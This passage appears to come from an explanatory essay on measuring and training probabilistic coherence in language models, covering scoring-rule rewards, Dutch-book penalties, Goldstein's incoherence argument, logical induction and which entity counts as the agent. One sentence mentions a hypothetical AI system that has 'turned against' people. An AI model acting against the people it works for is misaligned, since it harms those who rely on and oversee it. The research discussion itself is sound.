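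The tester can also ask the two questions in separate conversations, telling the model in each that it will face a second question elsewhere and that a coin flip will decide which bet pays. An integrating model might then bet on the urn in each conversation, if it expects to do the same in the other. The test would show whether a description of the other bet is enough for the model to hedge.

With a persistent agent, the tester can assign the hedge directly. The agent starts with a ticket that pays £10 on red, on black or on some unrelated event. It then chooses between £10 on black and a known 49% chance of £10. After the draw, the tester flips a coin to decide whether to pay the ticket or the new choice.

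| Ticket already held | One measure, each colour 0.5 | Ambiguity-averse, isolates | Ambiguity-averse, integrates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Black | Known chance | Black |
| Black | Black | Known chance | Known chance |
| Unrelated event | Black | Known chance | Known chance |

Only the integrating agent's choice depends on the ticket. If the ticket and the new choice were both paid, this result would be harder to interpret, because a risk-averse agent with a single probability measure also has reason to avoid a second bet on black. If a coin flip decides which one is paid, an agent that maximises expected utility no longer has that reason.

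Both designs need a version in which the urn is known to be half red and half black. A model that understands the offer should prefer the urn's 50% to the known 49%, so the share of answers that choose the 49% gives an estimate of how often the model answers carelessly. Each question should also be asked many times, with the options in both orders. A model that answered at random would choose the known chance in half of the single questions, but would choose it for both colours in only a quarter of the pairs. This is close to the pattern that Baillon and colleagues attribute to hedging.

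## Payoffs in prompts and rewards in training

Payment rules affect only agents that care about the payment. A language model that "wins" £10 in a prompt receives no money, unlike a student who wins it in a laboratory experiment. A tester who offers a model a bet therefore needs some other reason to believe that the payoff influences its choice.

### What could count as an incentive

A payoff described in a prompt is only text. It can affect the answer because the model has learned how people respond to such offers, or because it follows an instruction to earn as many points as possible. To count the choice as incentivised, the tester must assume that the model understands the rule and answers as someone who wanted the payoff would. If the prompt also gives the model a goal, the experiment measures how well the model pursues that goal but shows little about what it would pursue otherwise.

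The training program uses rewards to change the model's parameters, which makes outputs that earn a high reward more likely. But nobody rewards the model for the answers it gives to users after training ends. Anyone who treats those answers as incentivised must assume that training came close to maximising the reward and that users' questions resemble the ones used in training.

An agent that works on a task for several days may also gain resources it can use later, such as computing time or money in an account. This is the closest parallel to paying a person. The parallel holds only if the agent expects the tester to deliver the resource, keeps it after the choice, and can use it for something it is pursuing.

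The value of a resource may not be proportional to its amount. Suppose an agent needs 1,000 credits of computing time to finish a job and has no use for any more. With 600 credits, it should stake 400 at even odds on a home win that it considers 30% likely, because without the bet it is certain to fail. With 1,000 credits, it should refuse the same bet even if it considers a home win 90% likely. A tester who assumed that it maximised expected credits would misjudge its beliefs in both cases. The binarised rule avoids this problem by paying in chances of a single prize, which could be all the credits the agent still needs.

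Yamin and colleagues assumed no particular utility function when they tested whether models' decisions fit their stated probabilities. Experimenters can usually assume that a human participant prefers more money to less. Yamin and colleagues consider any specific utility function hard to justify for a language model, and add that it is difficult to give a model a credible incentive in a simulation.

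### Payoffs described in a prompt

Researchers disagree about whether prompts to language models should describe payments. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 12 published experiments. Four described a hypothetical payment, six did not, and two did so for only some tasks.

Wang and colleagues then tested whether it matters. Four models, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, each made 25 decisions in a row. Each time, the model divided 100 points between two assets, each with a 50% chance of being the only one to pay out. The returns per point changed every round. The researchers told the model in the prompt that one randomly chosen decision would determine its payoff. They ran the series 100 times per model and used the CCEI to measure consistency. The CCEI is 1 when some utility function can explain all the choices.

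Removing the payment rule made almost no difference. The largest reported effect was a fall of 0.004 in GPT-4o's average. The new prompt also replaced an instruction to maximise the payoff with one to choose the solutions "that you like most", so even this small change may not be due to removing the payment rule. GPT-4o's average was already 1.000 with the rule, so it could not have improved.

Larger stakes made Qwen's choices less consistent. The table gives its average CCEI for the investment task and for a second task in which it divided points between itself and someone else.

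| Returns multiplied by | Investing | Sharing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.980 | 0.994 |
| 10 | 0.932 | 0.991 |
| 100 | 0.899 | 0.968 |
| 1,000 | 0.802 | 0.935 |

Greater caution at higher stakes would not lower the index, because someone who is equally cautious in all 25 rounds still makes consistent choices. Multiplying every return by 1,000 also leaves the index unchanged if the model divides its points as before. The index more likely fell because the larger numbers were harder for a small model to handle. The worked example in the prompt still used returns of $0.80 and $0.20 per point, even when the returns in the real questions were a thousand times larger than before. Putting all 25 investment decisions in one prompt lowered Qwen's index further, to 0.739, so the layout of the questions mattered more than a thousandfold increase in the stakes.

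Wang and colleagues recommend describing the payment anyway, to keep the results comparable with experiments on people. They suspect the description changes little because a language model may have no utility function of its own, and so less reason than a person to misreport. But a model can misreport without a reason. Yamin and colleagues point out that fine-tuning may lead a model to state systematically distorted probabilities, and describing a payment may do nothing to correct them.

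A tester could find out whether a described scoring rule has any effect by also describing an improper one. Suppose a model gives a home win a probability of 0.8 when the prompt mentions no payment. If the prompt sets a penalty equal to the squared error, the model's best report is still 0.8. If the penalty is the absolute difference between the report and the outcome, its best report is 1. A model that answers 0.8 in all three cases has either ignored the payment or failed to work out the best answer, so its truthful report can't be attributed to the proper rule. A model that switches to 1 under the improper rule can at least follow the incentive in the prompt.

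### Training with a proper score

Scoring rules have a more direct use in training. Developers often train models to reason by rewarding correct answers with 1 and wrong answers with 0. This encourages guessing, because a wrong answer costs no more than an admission of ignorance, and a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a penalty for misplaced confidence. Their method works as follows:

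1. The model reasons about a question, gives an answer, considers how uncertain it is, and states a confidence $q$ that the answer is correct.
2. A program compares the answer with the known correct one and sets $c=1$ if they match and $c=0$ if they don't.
3. The response earns a reward of $c-(q-c)^2$.
4. The training program compares several responses to the same question and adjusts the model to make those with above-average rewards more likely.

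If an answer has probability $p$ of being correct, the expected reward is

$$p-\left[p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2\right]=p^2-(q-p)^2.$$

For any given answer, the best confidence is therefore $q=p$, and the reward is then $p^2$. This reward rises with $p$, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct.

Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the squared-error penalty alone, a model could get the highest possible score by giving an absurd answer with a confidence of 0. The logarithmic score is also proper, but it could not replace the squared error. An answer with a 50% chance of being correct would earn an average reward of $0.5+\ln 0.5$, or −0.19, while an absurd answer with a confidence of 0 would earn 0.

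Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, after removing some of those paragraphs. The model answered 62.1% of test questions correctly with a calibration error of 0.03, compared with 63.0% and 0.37 after training with the ordinary reward. On six other sets of questions, its calibration error was higher, at 0.21, but training with the ordinary reward raised the error from 0.40 to 0.46.

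The researchers also checked the model's confidence in competing answers. They asked it each question repeatedly, listed the different answers, and added up its average confidence in each. Only one answer could be correct, so the total should have been at most 1. On questions like those in training, the totals clustered around 1. On other questions they were often higher, though closer to 1 than when the model was trained with the ordinary reward.

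This reward does not enforce coherence, because it scores each answer separately. Suppose a home win has probability 0.7, and two models are asked separately about the home win and its negation. One assigns 0.75 and 0.25, and the other assigns 0.75 and 0.35. Every answer is off by 0.05, so both models have the same average loss under squared error, but only the first is coherent, because its probabilities sum to 1. Training that removed all errors would also remove the incoherence, but until then the reward does not favour coherent answers over incoherent ones with errors of the same size.

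### Coherence as a by-product

Training on outcomes can still improve coherence. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) used language models to turn news articles into about 52,000 forecasting questions, such as who would become prime minister of Ukraine by a certain date. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to answer these questions and state its confidence.

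The reward that Damani and colleagues used discouraged guesses on hard questions. If the best guess has a 10% chance of being correct, its expected reward is only 0.01, barely more than the 0 for answering "Unknown" with no confidence. The model gave answers like "Unknown" about 40% of the time. Chandak and colleagues therefore added a second point for being correct, which raises the expected reward for such a guess to 0.11, and the share of "Unknown"-type answers fell to about 4%.

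Training also made the model less confident in its wrong answers. One question asked which country would face a new 25% American tariff, and the correct answer was India. The model was wrong at all three stages of training that the paper shows, but its confidence fell from 0.85 to 0.6 and then to 0.3. In the middle of training, its written explanation for another forecast included a mention of the Brier score and the conclusion that it should be honest about its confidence. That single example doesn't establish whether such remarks affect the model's stated confidence or merely accompany it.

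Chandak and colleagues then tested the model on Paleka and colleagues' published consistency questions, which cover events up to 2028. The model had become more consistent, although the reward was never based on comparing two answers. The size of the improvement is unclear. The main text gives 44% on the arbitrage measure, while an appendix gives 15% and reports that consistency on negations got worse.

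Lower confidence may account for part of the improvement. The arbitrage measure in this test uses the logarithmic score, so the same error in a sum counts for more when the probabilities are near 0 or 1. A model whose probabilities became less extreme could therefore score better even if its sums were no closer to 1.

### Incoherence as a penalty

A developer could also penalise incoherence directly. Andrews proposes generating sets of logically related events, asking the model for their probabilities, and adding the arbitrage profit to the training loss. This requires no correct answers or human ratings, so a developer can create as many questions as needed. A second model could search for sets of questions on which the first does badly. Asking the same question in several wordings would extend the penalty to contradictions between them.

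The profit suits this purpose because it varies continuously with the answers, so even small improvements lower it. It also reaches zero only when no conflict remains among the answers, unlike a penalty for violating a few selected identities.

Andrews suggests similar penalties for choices. For Echenique and Saito's test of expected utility, he multiplies the larger quantity in each pair of purchases by the same factor, between 0 and 1, and ignores any pair in which that quantity is no longer the larger. The penalty is one minus the largest factor at which the choices pass. In the earlier example, a system bought 4 "home win" and 2 "no home win" claims at one set of prices, and 20 and 40 at another. The larger quantity in each pair is twice the smaller, so both pairs are ignored once the factor falls to 0.5. The violation then disappears, and the penalty is 0.5.

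He stresses that none of these penalties can replace other training signals, because they don't restrict *which* beliefs or goals the model has. A football match shows how serious this is. Suppose the true probabilities of a home win, a draw and an away win are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2:

| Answers | Arbitrage profit | Expected total squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.033 | 0.63 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
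| 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 1.60 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0 | 0.62 |

A coherence penalty would apply only to the first row, even though that row is almost correct. Being certain of an away win, the least likely result, would incur no penalty. Echenique and Saito's test, which is applied to choices, has the same loophole. A system that always buys equal numbers of every claim passes the test at any prices, but its purchases reveal nothing about its beliefs.

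Adding the squared error to the penalty solves the problem in principle. The correct probabilities have the lowest squared error and no arbitrage profit, so they get the best total however heavily the developer weights the penalty. The weight still matters for a model that does not yet give the correct probabilities. If the developer multiplies the profit by more than about 1.1, answering one third to everything scores better than the nearly correct answers in the first row. Certainty of a home win scores better than those answers only if the weight is above about 11.

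### What happened in training

Dragonevskiy tested such a penalty on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model. The basic training rewarded correct yes/no answers about known facts. To this he added the profit that an opponent could guarantee by betting on a statement and its negation, or on the same statement in two question formats. (He calls these "bounded" Dutch books because each combines only a few statements.)

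In the first experiment, the penalty nearly eliminated the negation errors, but two of the four runs collapsed. In both, the model did no better than chance on questions that required chaining two comparisons. Dragonevskiy found that a collapsed model either answered 0.5 to everything or gave extreme answers that agreed with one another but were unrelated to the truth.

He then added a squared-error term for statements whose truth was known, including negations, and reduced the weight on the penalty from 1 to 0.3. In this second experiment, eight of ten runs met his criterion for stability, and a ninth narrowly missed it. The table compares the two experiments and a later one that used the squared-error term without the penalty. Profits are per unit staked, on statements the model had not seen in training.

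| Training | Profit from negations (median) | Profit between formats (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.237 | 0.097 |
| Facts | 0.282 | 0.116 |
| Facts and squared error | 0.118 | 0.137 |
| Facts and penalty | 0.003 | 0.043 |
| Facts, squared error and penalty | 0.0015 | 0.041 |

Training on facts alone raised the model's accuracy on new facts from 55% to 83% but did not make it more coherent, even though that training already used a proper scoring rule, the logarithmic score. Adding the squared-error term reduced the negation errors, probably because it scored the negations too. Only the penalty improved agreement between formats. Training with all three signals made the model more coherent without visibly lowering its accuracy on new facts, which was 85%.

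The experiments do not establish that the squared-error term alone prevented the collapses. In the second experiment, Dragonevskiy also saved the model every 200 steps and kept the version that did best on a mixture of accuracy and coherence. This selection would have filtered out some collapses even without the squared-error term. A run with the penalty and this selection, but without the squared-error term, would separate the two effects.

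Larger models need different settings. With the same weights on the penalty and the squared error, one of four runs on a 7-billion-parameter model collapsed, and its accuracy on facts fell to 51%. Halving the first weight or raising the second avoided this in four further runs. All of these models are small by current standards, the test questions came from the same templates as the training questions, and the paper has had no outside review.

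Some coherence carried over to new wording. Dragonevskiy trained a second kind of model, Phi-3.5, on negations of the form "it is not the case that" and tested it on "it is false that". The profit on the new wording was 0.005, compared with 0.126 for the same model without the penalty. The profit on the training wording was practically zero, so part of what the model learned was specific to that wording.

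The penalty also depends on someone knowing which statements are logically related. Ordinary text doesn't come with a list of these relations, so Dragonevskiy trained a small network to find profitable bets. The network had to divide its stakes among four genuine combinations and four decoys, such as a statement paired with the negation of an unrelated one. The share it staked on the genuine combinations rose from 50% to about 75% over training. The model trained against this network became about as coherent as one trained against the exact calculation.

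A less demanding alternative to training is to correct the model's answers afterwards, but Paleka and colleagues found that this brought no reliable gain in accuracy. Dragonevskiy got mixed results from replacing the untrained model's answers with nearby coherent ones. The share of answers on the right side of one half rose from 53% to 61% for statements paired with their negations, but fell from 50% to 47% for pairs that differed only in wording or format. This fall is consistent with the accuracy theorem, which concerns squared error. Suppose a statement is true and the model gives it 0.6 in one wording and 0.1 in another. Replacing both with 0.35 lowers the total squared error from 0.97 to 0.85, but the number of answers on the right side of one half falls from one to zero.

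The loophole for certainty also affects how to interpret the scores of models without such training. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had a median profit close to zero before Dragonevskiy trained it, but it gave almost every answer with near-total confidence, even about invented objects for which it had no evidence. SmolLM3-3B, from another developer, was much more confident about real facts than about invented ones. A tester who asks both kinds of question can therefore see whether a low arbitrage profit comes with sensible uncertainty or indiscriminate confidence.

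## Whether a language model can have one probability measure at all

Training can make a language model more coherent, but perhaps only up to a point. Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that a system that works by predicting the next word is bound to give incoherent probabilities, however large it is. Even if he is wrong, no reasoner can work out every logical relation between its beliefs, and a model that holds thousands of separate conversations may not be a single agent.

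### Goldstein's argument

Suppose a tester asks a model several related questions in separate conversations. Goldstein's argument has three premises:

- **Output.** The model computes a probability for each possible next word. It then outputs the most probable word (*greedy selection*) or draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities.
- **Semantic coherence.** The probabilities of the model's answers depend on what the questions mean. For example, "yes" to "Will the home side win?" has the same probability as "no" to "Will the home side fail to win?"
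- **Uncertainty.** When the question is how likely an event is, the model spreads its probability over several possible answers.

In his example, adapted here to a football match, a model is divided between three forecasts. Each forecast is coherent and is weighted by the probability that the model answers according to it.

| Forecast | Weight | Home win | Draw | Home side does not lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
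| X | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Y | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Z | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Most probable answer | | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Weighted average | | 21% | 25% | 46% |

Under greedy selection, the model takes its probabilities for a home win and a draw from X. But Y and Z both give the home side a 30% chance of not losing, and together they outweigh X, so the model gives 30% for that event. An opponent can sell the model £1 tickets on a home win and a draw for a total of £0.70, buy a £1 ticket on "the home side does not lose" from it for £0.30, and keep £0.40 whatever happens. A person who was unsure which forecast to believe would average them, and the averages are coherent.

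Choices can be incoherent in the same way. Suppose a model ranks three actions from best to worst, giving a weight of 0.4 to the ranking ABC and 0.2 each to BCA, CAB and CBA. It then prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each with a total weight of 0.6. If it would pay a little to exchange an action for one it prefers, an opponent can move it from C to B, from B to A and from A back to C, leaving it with the same action and less money.

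These results need more than the three premises. As Goldstein explains in a footnote, the most probable forecast must have a weight below one half, and the other forecasts must agree with one another on some events and disagree on others. If X had a weight above one half, its answer to every question would be the most probable one, and the model's answers would be coherent.

Goldstein thinks a model that draws its answers at random is even less coherent, because it can contradict itself on a single question. But over many repetitions its answers would average 21%, 25% and 46%, which are coherent. If his argument is right, averaging repeated answers should therefore remove this kind of incoherence. For GPT-OSS-120B, Andrews and Sarkar found that averaging five answers lowered the arbitrage profit only modestly, so random choice between coherent forecasts can't be the main cause of that model's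 incoherence.

### The premises and current models

Real models don't satisfy semantic coherence, as Qwen's large negation errors in Li and colleagues' study show. Goldstein mentions the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can't answer the question "Who was the first woman in space?" He replies that his argument then shows that either the token probabilities or the answers are incoherent.

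He also expects training on text to favour semantic coherence, since people who accept a claim usually accept what follows from it. Dragonevskiy's example of two authors who disagree is an exception. If each writes in their own style 60% of the time and in the other's style otherwise, a perfect predictor of their text gives the disputed claim a probability of 0.6 in one style and 0.4 in the other, and more data would not close this gap.

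The uncertainty premise is plausible for a model trained only to predict text, because people write different things about how likely an event is. Goldstein adds that training penalises extreme predictions. He sets aside the later stages of training as irrelevant, but they bear directly on this premise. Wagner and Abend (2026) point out in *Express Your Doubts* that developers reward individual responses, so a model gets the highest reward by putting all its probability on the best one. Under a proper scoring rule, the best response in the example is the average. If a home win has probability 0.21, reporting 21% gives an expected squared error of 0.166, and reporting 30% gives 0.174. Developers usually also penalise a model for moving far from its original probabilities, so some spread remains. But greedy selection still gives the right answer as long as that answer is the most probable one.

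Reasoning before answering weakens the output premise. A model can write out the three forecasts, average them and then answer 21%, which makes the final word nearly certain. But it may write out different forecasts in another conversation, so its answers could still conflict. The evidence on whether reasoning helps is mixed. Andrews cites a study by Tak and colleagues in which models that used more reasoning tokens satisfied the axioms of expected utility much better. Andrews also reports, however, that substantial violations remain in forecasts by models with extended reasoning. Potash found that persistent incoherence was unrelated to the length of the reasoning.

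A language model could avoid the problem by using tools. It could store probabilities for a home win, a draw and an away win in a file, and use a program to calculate every other answer from them. Wagner and Abend similarly propose that a language model use its reasoning to build a formal statistical model and take probabilities from that. If the language model used the same file in every conversation, its answers would be coherent apart from copying errors, but the probability measure would belong to the whole system rather than to the language model alone.

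Goldstein accepts that a model can be coherent within one conversation, where it can use its earlier answers. After giving 30% for a home win and 40% for a draw, a capable model will give 70% for "the home side does not lose". But if a tester asked about "does not lose" first, the model would give 30%, and its answers for a win and a draw would then have to sum to 30%. The answers are coherent within each conversation, but which measure they fit depends on the order of the questions.

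### Somewhat incoherent, or incoherent enough to matter

Even where Goldstein's argument guarantees some incoherence, the amount may be small. In his setting, every answer comes from one of the model's forecasts. If no two forecasts differ by more than 2 percentage points on any event, every answer is within 2 points of forecast X. The arbitrage profit equals the distance to the nearest coherent forecast, so it cannot exceed 0.02 per unit staked. The profit in the example is larger, at 0.133, because the forecasts differ by up to 40 points.

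Coherence varied about 4.5-fold across the seven models that Potash tested, and in the most coherent model the direct and implied answers differed by 1.5 percentage points on average. A fault common to all next-word predictors can't explain this variation by itself. A gap of 1.5 points makes little difference to someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella, but it could be costly to someone trading at prices accurate to one point.

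Goldstein mainly asks whether models have beliefs at all, since many philosophers hold that a system must be reasonably coherent to have beliefs. He suggests that being as coherent as people might be enough. GPT-5 met that standard in Imannezhad and colleagues' experiment, where it broke the conjunction rule about a third as often as people did, although it had access to its recent answers.

He also argues that beliefs and desires explain human choices apart from some noise and bias, whereas token probabilities already explain everything a model outputs. But nerve cells also explain human choices, and a low-level explanation like that doesn't rule out a useful higher-level one. Smolin and Wilder found that one hidden belief per case predicted most of the answers of capable models.

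Goldstein sees a possible safety benefit, because people could use such circular trades to take resources from an AI system that had turned against them. This would work only if the system kept no record of its earlier trades, so he suggests that models may be safer when their conversations are short.

### The probability of a sentence

A model's probability for a sentence is not its probability for the event the sentence describes. Wagner and Abend give several reasons, one of which is that many sentences can describe the same event. If a model gives 0.4 to "heads", 0.2 to "the coin landed on heads" and 0.4 to "tails", its total for heads is 0.6, but a tester who compares only the one-word answers will conclude that it gives heads and tails equal probability. Adding up the different wordings helps in simple cases, but it is unclear how to count a reply such as "probably heads".

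How often people write about something can also differ from how often it happens. Language models have described bananas as green, presumably because people rarely mention that a banana is yellow. People can also believe things that the evidence doesn't support. In an example from Wagner and Abend, based on a survey of American adults, 10% of people say that the Earth is flat. A model that reproduced the survey would say so in one conversation out of ten, although the evidence doesn't give the claim a 10% chance of being true.

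The most serious problem for testers is that the probability a model should give to an answer can differ from the probability of the event the answer describes. Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time, and a model has to predict the next toss. The model is right 70% of the time if it always says "heads", but only 58% of the time if it says "heads" in 70% of its answers, because $0.7^2+0.3^2=0.58$. A model trained to give correct answers should therefore give the word "heads" a probability near 1, even if it has learned that the coin lands heads with probability 0.7.

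A model that puts almost all its token probability on the best answer can fail a coherence check even though its beliefs are coherent. Suppose it believes that a home win, a draw and an away win have probabilities 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. Each result is more likely not to happen, so the best answer to a separate yes/no question about each is "no". The token probabilities of "yes" will then sum to about 0 instead of 1.

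This explanation doesn't cover every failure. The same model would answer "no" to "home win" and "yes" to "no home win", so it would pass a negation check. But Qwen's token probabilities for a statement and its negation are often both below one half, which looks more like a general leaning towards the word "no". A tester can check for both effects by asking about events with known probabilities, such as drawing red from an urn with 70 red balls out of 100. If the token probability of "yes" is 0.99 for red and 0.01 for not red, the model is giving verdicts. If it is 0.5 for red and 0.1 for not red, the model leans towards "no".

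Wagner and Abend recommend asking the model to write its probability instead. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, the most accurate answer to "how likely is heads?" is 70%, so training a model to answer well does not reward exaggeration. They admit that written probabilities are often badly calibrated, but they think better training can fix this.

### What no reasoner can compute

Any reasoner with limited time will be incoherent about some logical facts. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. The claim is either true in every possible state or false in every possible state, so a probability measure must give it a probability of 1 or 0. Someone who hasn't calculated the digit might sensibly give the claim a probability of 0.1, which is incoherent.

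An opponent who has calculated the digit can make a guaranteed profit by betting against that 0.1. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) point out in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* that a reasoner would have to know all logical facts to be safe from every such opponent. Philosophers call this *logical omniscience*. No computer program can achieve it, because no algorithm can decide every statement of arithmetic.

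Difficult logic doesn't explain most of the failures that researchers have found in language models. For example, it is easy to see that the range from −1 to 1 standard deviations includes every return between 0 and 1. A tester can ask the model whether one event includes the other. If the model answers correctly but still gives the smaller event a higher probability, missing logical knowledge doesn't explain the failure.

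Garrabrant and colleagues propose a weaker standard for reasoners that cannot know everything, the *logical induction criterion*. It works roughly as follows:

1. Each day, the reasoner gives every logical statement a probability, which is also the price of a ticket that pays £1 if the statement is true.
2. A separate process, such as a program that searches for proofs, gradually establishes more and more statements.
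3. A trader follows a strategy for buying and selling tickets at each day's prices. On day $n$, the time it takes to work out its trades can grow no faster than some fixed power of $n$.
4. The trader exploits the reasoner if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay below some fixed amount.

A reasoner meets the criterion if no trader that can calculate its trades fairly quickly can inflict unlimited losses on it. De Finetti's standard is stricter because it forbids every guaranteed loss.

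Suppose each day's tickets concern a new digit of π, too far along for any trader to calculate in time. About one digit in ten is a 7. If the reasoner keeps pricing the £1 ticket on 7 at £0.05, a trader that buys one each day will pay £50 for 1,000 tickets and eventually collect about £100. The trader's gains grow without limit, and it can limit its losses in a bad run by starting with small stakes. The reasoner must therefore move its price towards £0.10. The same applies to the other nine digits, so the ten prices approach a sum of £1 long before anyone knows the answers, which makes the reasoner approximately coherent about the fact that only one digit can be correct.

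Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer program can meet the criterion, and that its probabilities become fully coherent in the limit. They call their algorithm impractical because it is inefficient and may take extremely long to approach that limit. The criterion also cannot serve directly as a test. A reasoner that meets it would still meet it if its probabilities were changed on any finite number of days, so no finite set of answers can prove a violation. Testers can borrow the idea of limiting the opponent, as Dragonevskiy does by letting opponents combine only a few statements at a time.

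### Which entity should be coherent

A coherence test treats several answers as one agent's beliefs, but it is unclear which of a language model's answers belong to the same agent. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) review the candidates for that agent, including the model's weights (its trained parameters), the hardware, a single conversation and a persona (a character the model adopts). The hardware is a poor candidate because one conversation can run on servers in several places, and one server can handle many conversations.

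Beckmann and Butlin find the case for a single conversation stronger. As a model produces each token, it retrieves information it stored while processing the earlier ones. In Llama 3 70B, 64,000 such links connect the 101st token to the previous 100. Separate conversations use the same weights but have no such links between them. Beckmann and Butlin also take seriously the idea that the relevant entity is a persona, either within one conversation or across many.

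Some philosophers use coherence to decide which entity has the beliefs. On one view that Beckmann and Butlin describe, it is an entity whose behaviour an observer can predict by attributing a simple, coherent set of beliefs and desires to it. A tester who chose the entity this way could not then report its coherence as a discovery.

Andrews proposes testing for coherence only within one role, so that a forecaster and a gambler played by the same model are not treated as a single agent. The tester needs to define the role in advance, though. Andrews and Sarkar found that mentioning the user's morning coffee made a model's answers less coherent, even though this would not ordinarily count as a change of role.

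Even in a single role, a model can reach different beliefs in different conversations. Smolin and Wilder measured this in Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, using 30 cases from each of three domains. For each case, they had the model reason about the question five times, without asking it to settle on a number. They then continued each line of reasoning five times, asking for a probability each time. About half of the variation in the answers to a case came from differences between the lines of reasoning, and the rest arose after the reasoning was complete.

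They also used a model's stated probabilities to predict its decisions, and vice versa. These predictions were generally more accurate when the probabilities and decisions came from the same line of reasoning, but they usually still worked when the reasoning differed. The model's weights therefore seem to give it similar beliefs in every conversation, which the reasoning in each conversation then modifies.

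Some apparent incoherence may thus come from differences between conversations. Suppose a model's answers about a home win and about its negation each vary with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and half of each variance comes from the reasoning. If the tester asks the two questions in separate conversations, the sum of the answers has a standard deviation of about 14 points. If the tester asks both questions after the same reasoning, anything in it that raises one answer should lower the other by the same amount. These shifts cancel, and the standard deviation of the sum falls to 10 points.

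The choice of entity can decide the result completely. Suppose a model gives these answers in three conversations:

| Conversation | Role | Home win | No home win |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecaster | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 2 | Forecaster | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | Gambler | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The same six numbers give three different results:

| Entity tested | Arbitrage profit per unit staked | Interpretation |
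|---|---|---|
| The weights | 0.10 | One incoherent agent |
| Each role | 0.05 for the forecaster, 0 for the gambler | An incoherent forecaster who disagrees with a coherent gambler |
| Each conversation | 0 | Three coherent agents who disagree |

One could also treat the three conversations as a set of measures, like the set a maxmin agent uses, in which the probability of a home win ranges from 0.40 to 0.60.

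Matta and colleagues note that bets at incoherent prices lose money however many conversations they are spread over, so calling the conflict a disagreement doesn't prevent the loss. If the bets in all three conversations are made from one company's account, an opponent can buy a ticket on the home win for £0.40 in conversation 3, sell it for £0.60 in conversation 1, and take £0.20 from the company. The company should therefore test all the conversations together for coherence. Someone who acts only on a forecast from one conversation needs only that conversation to be coherent.
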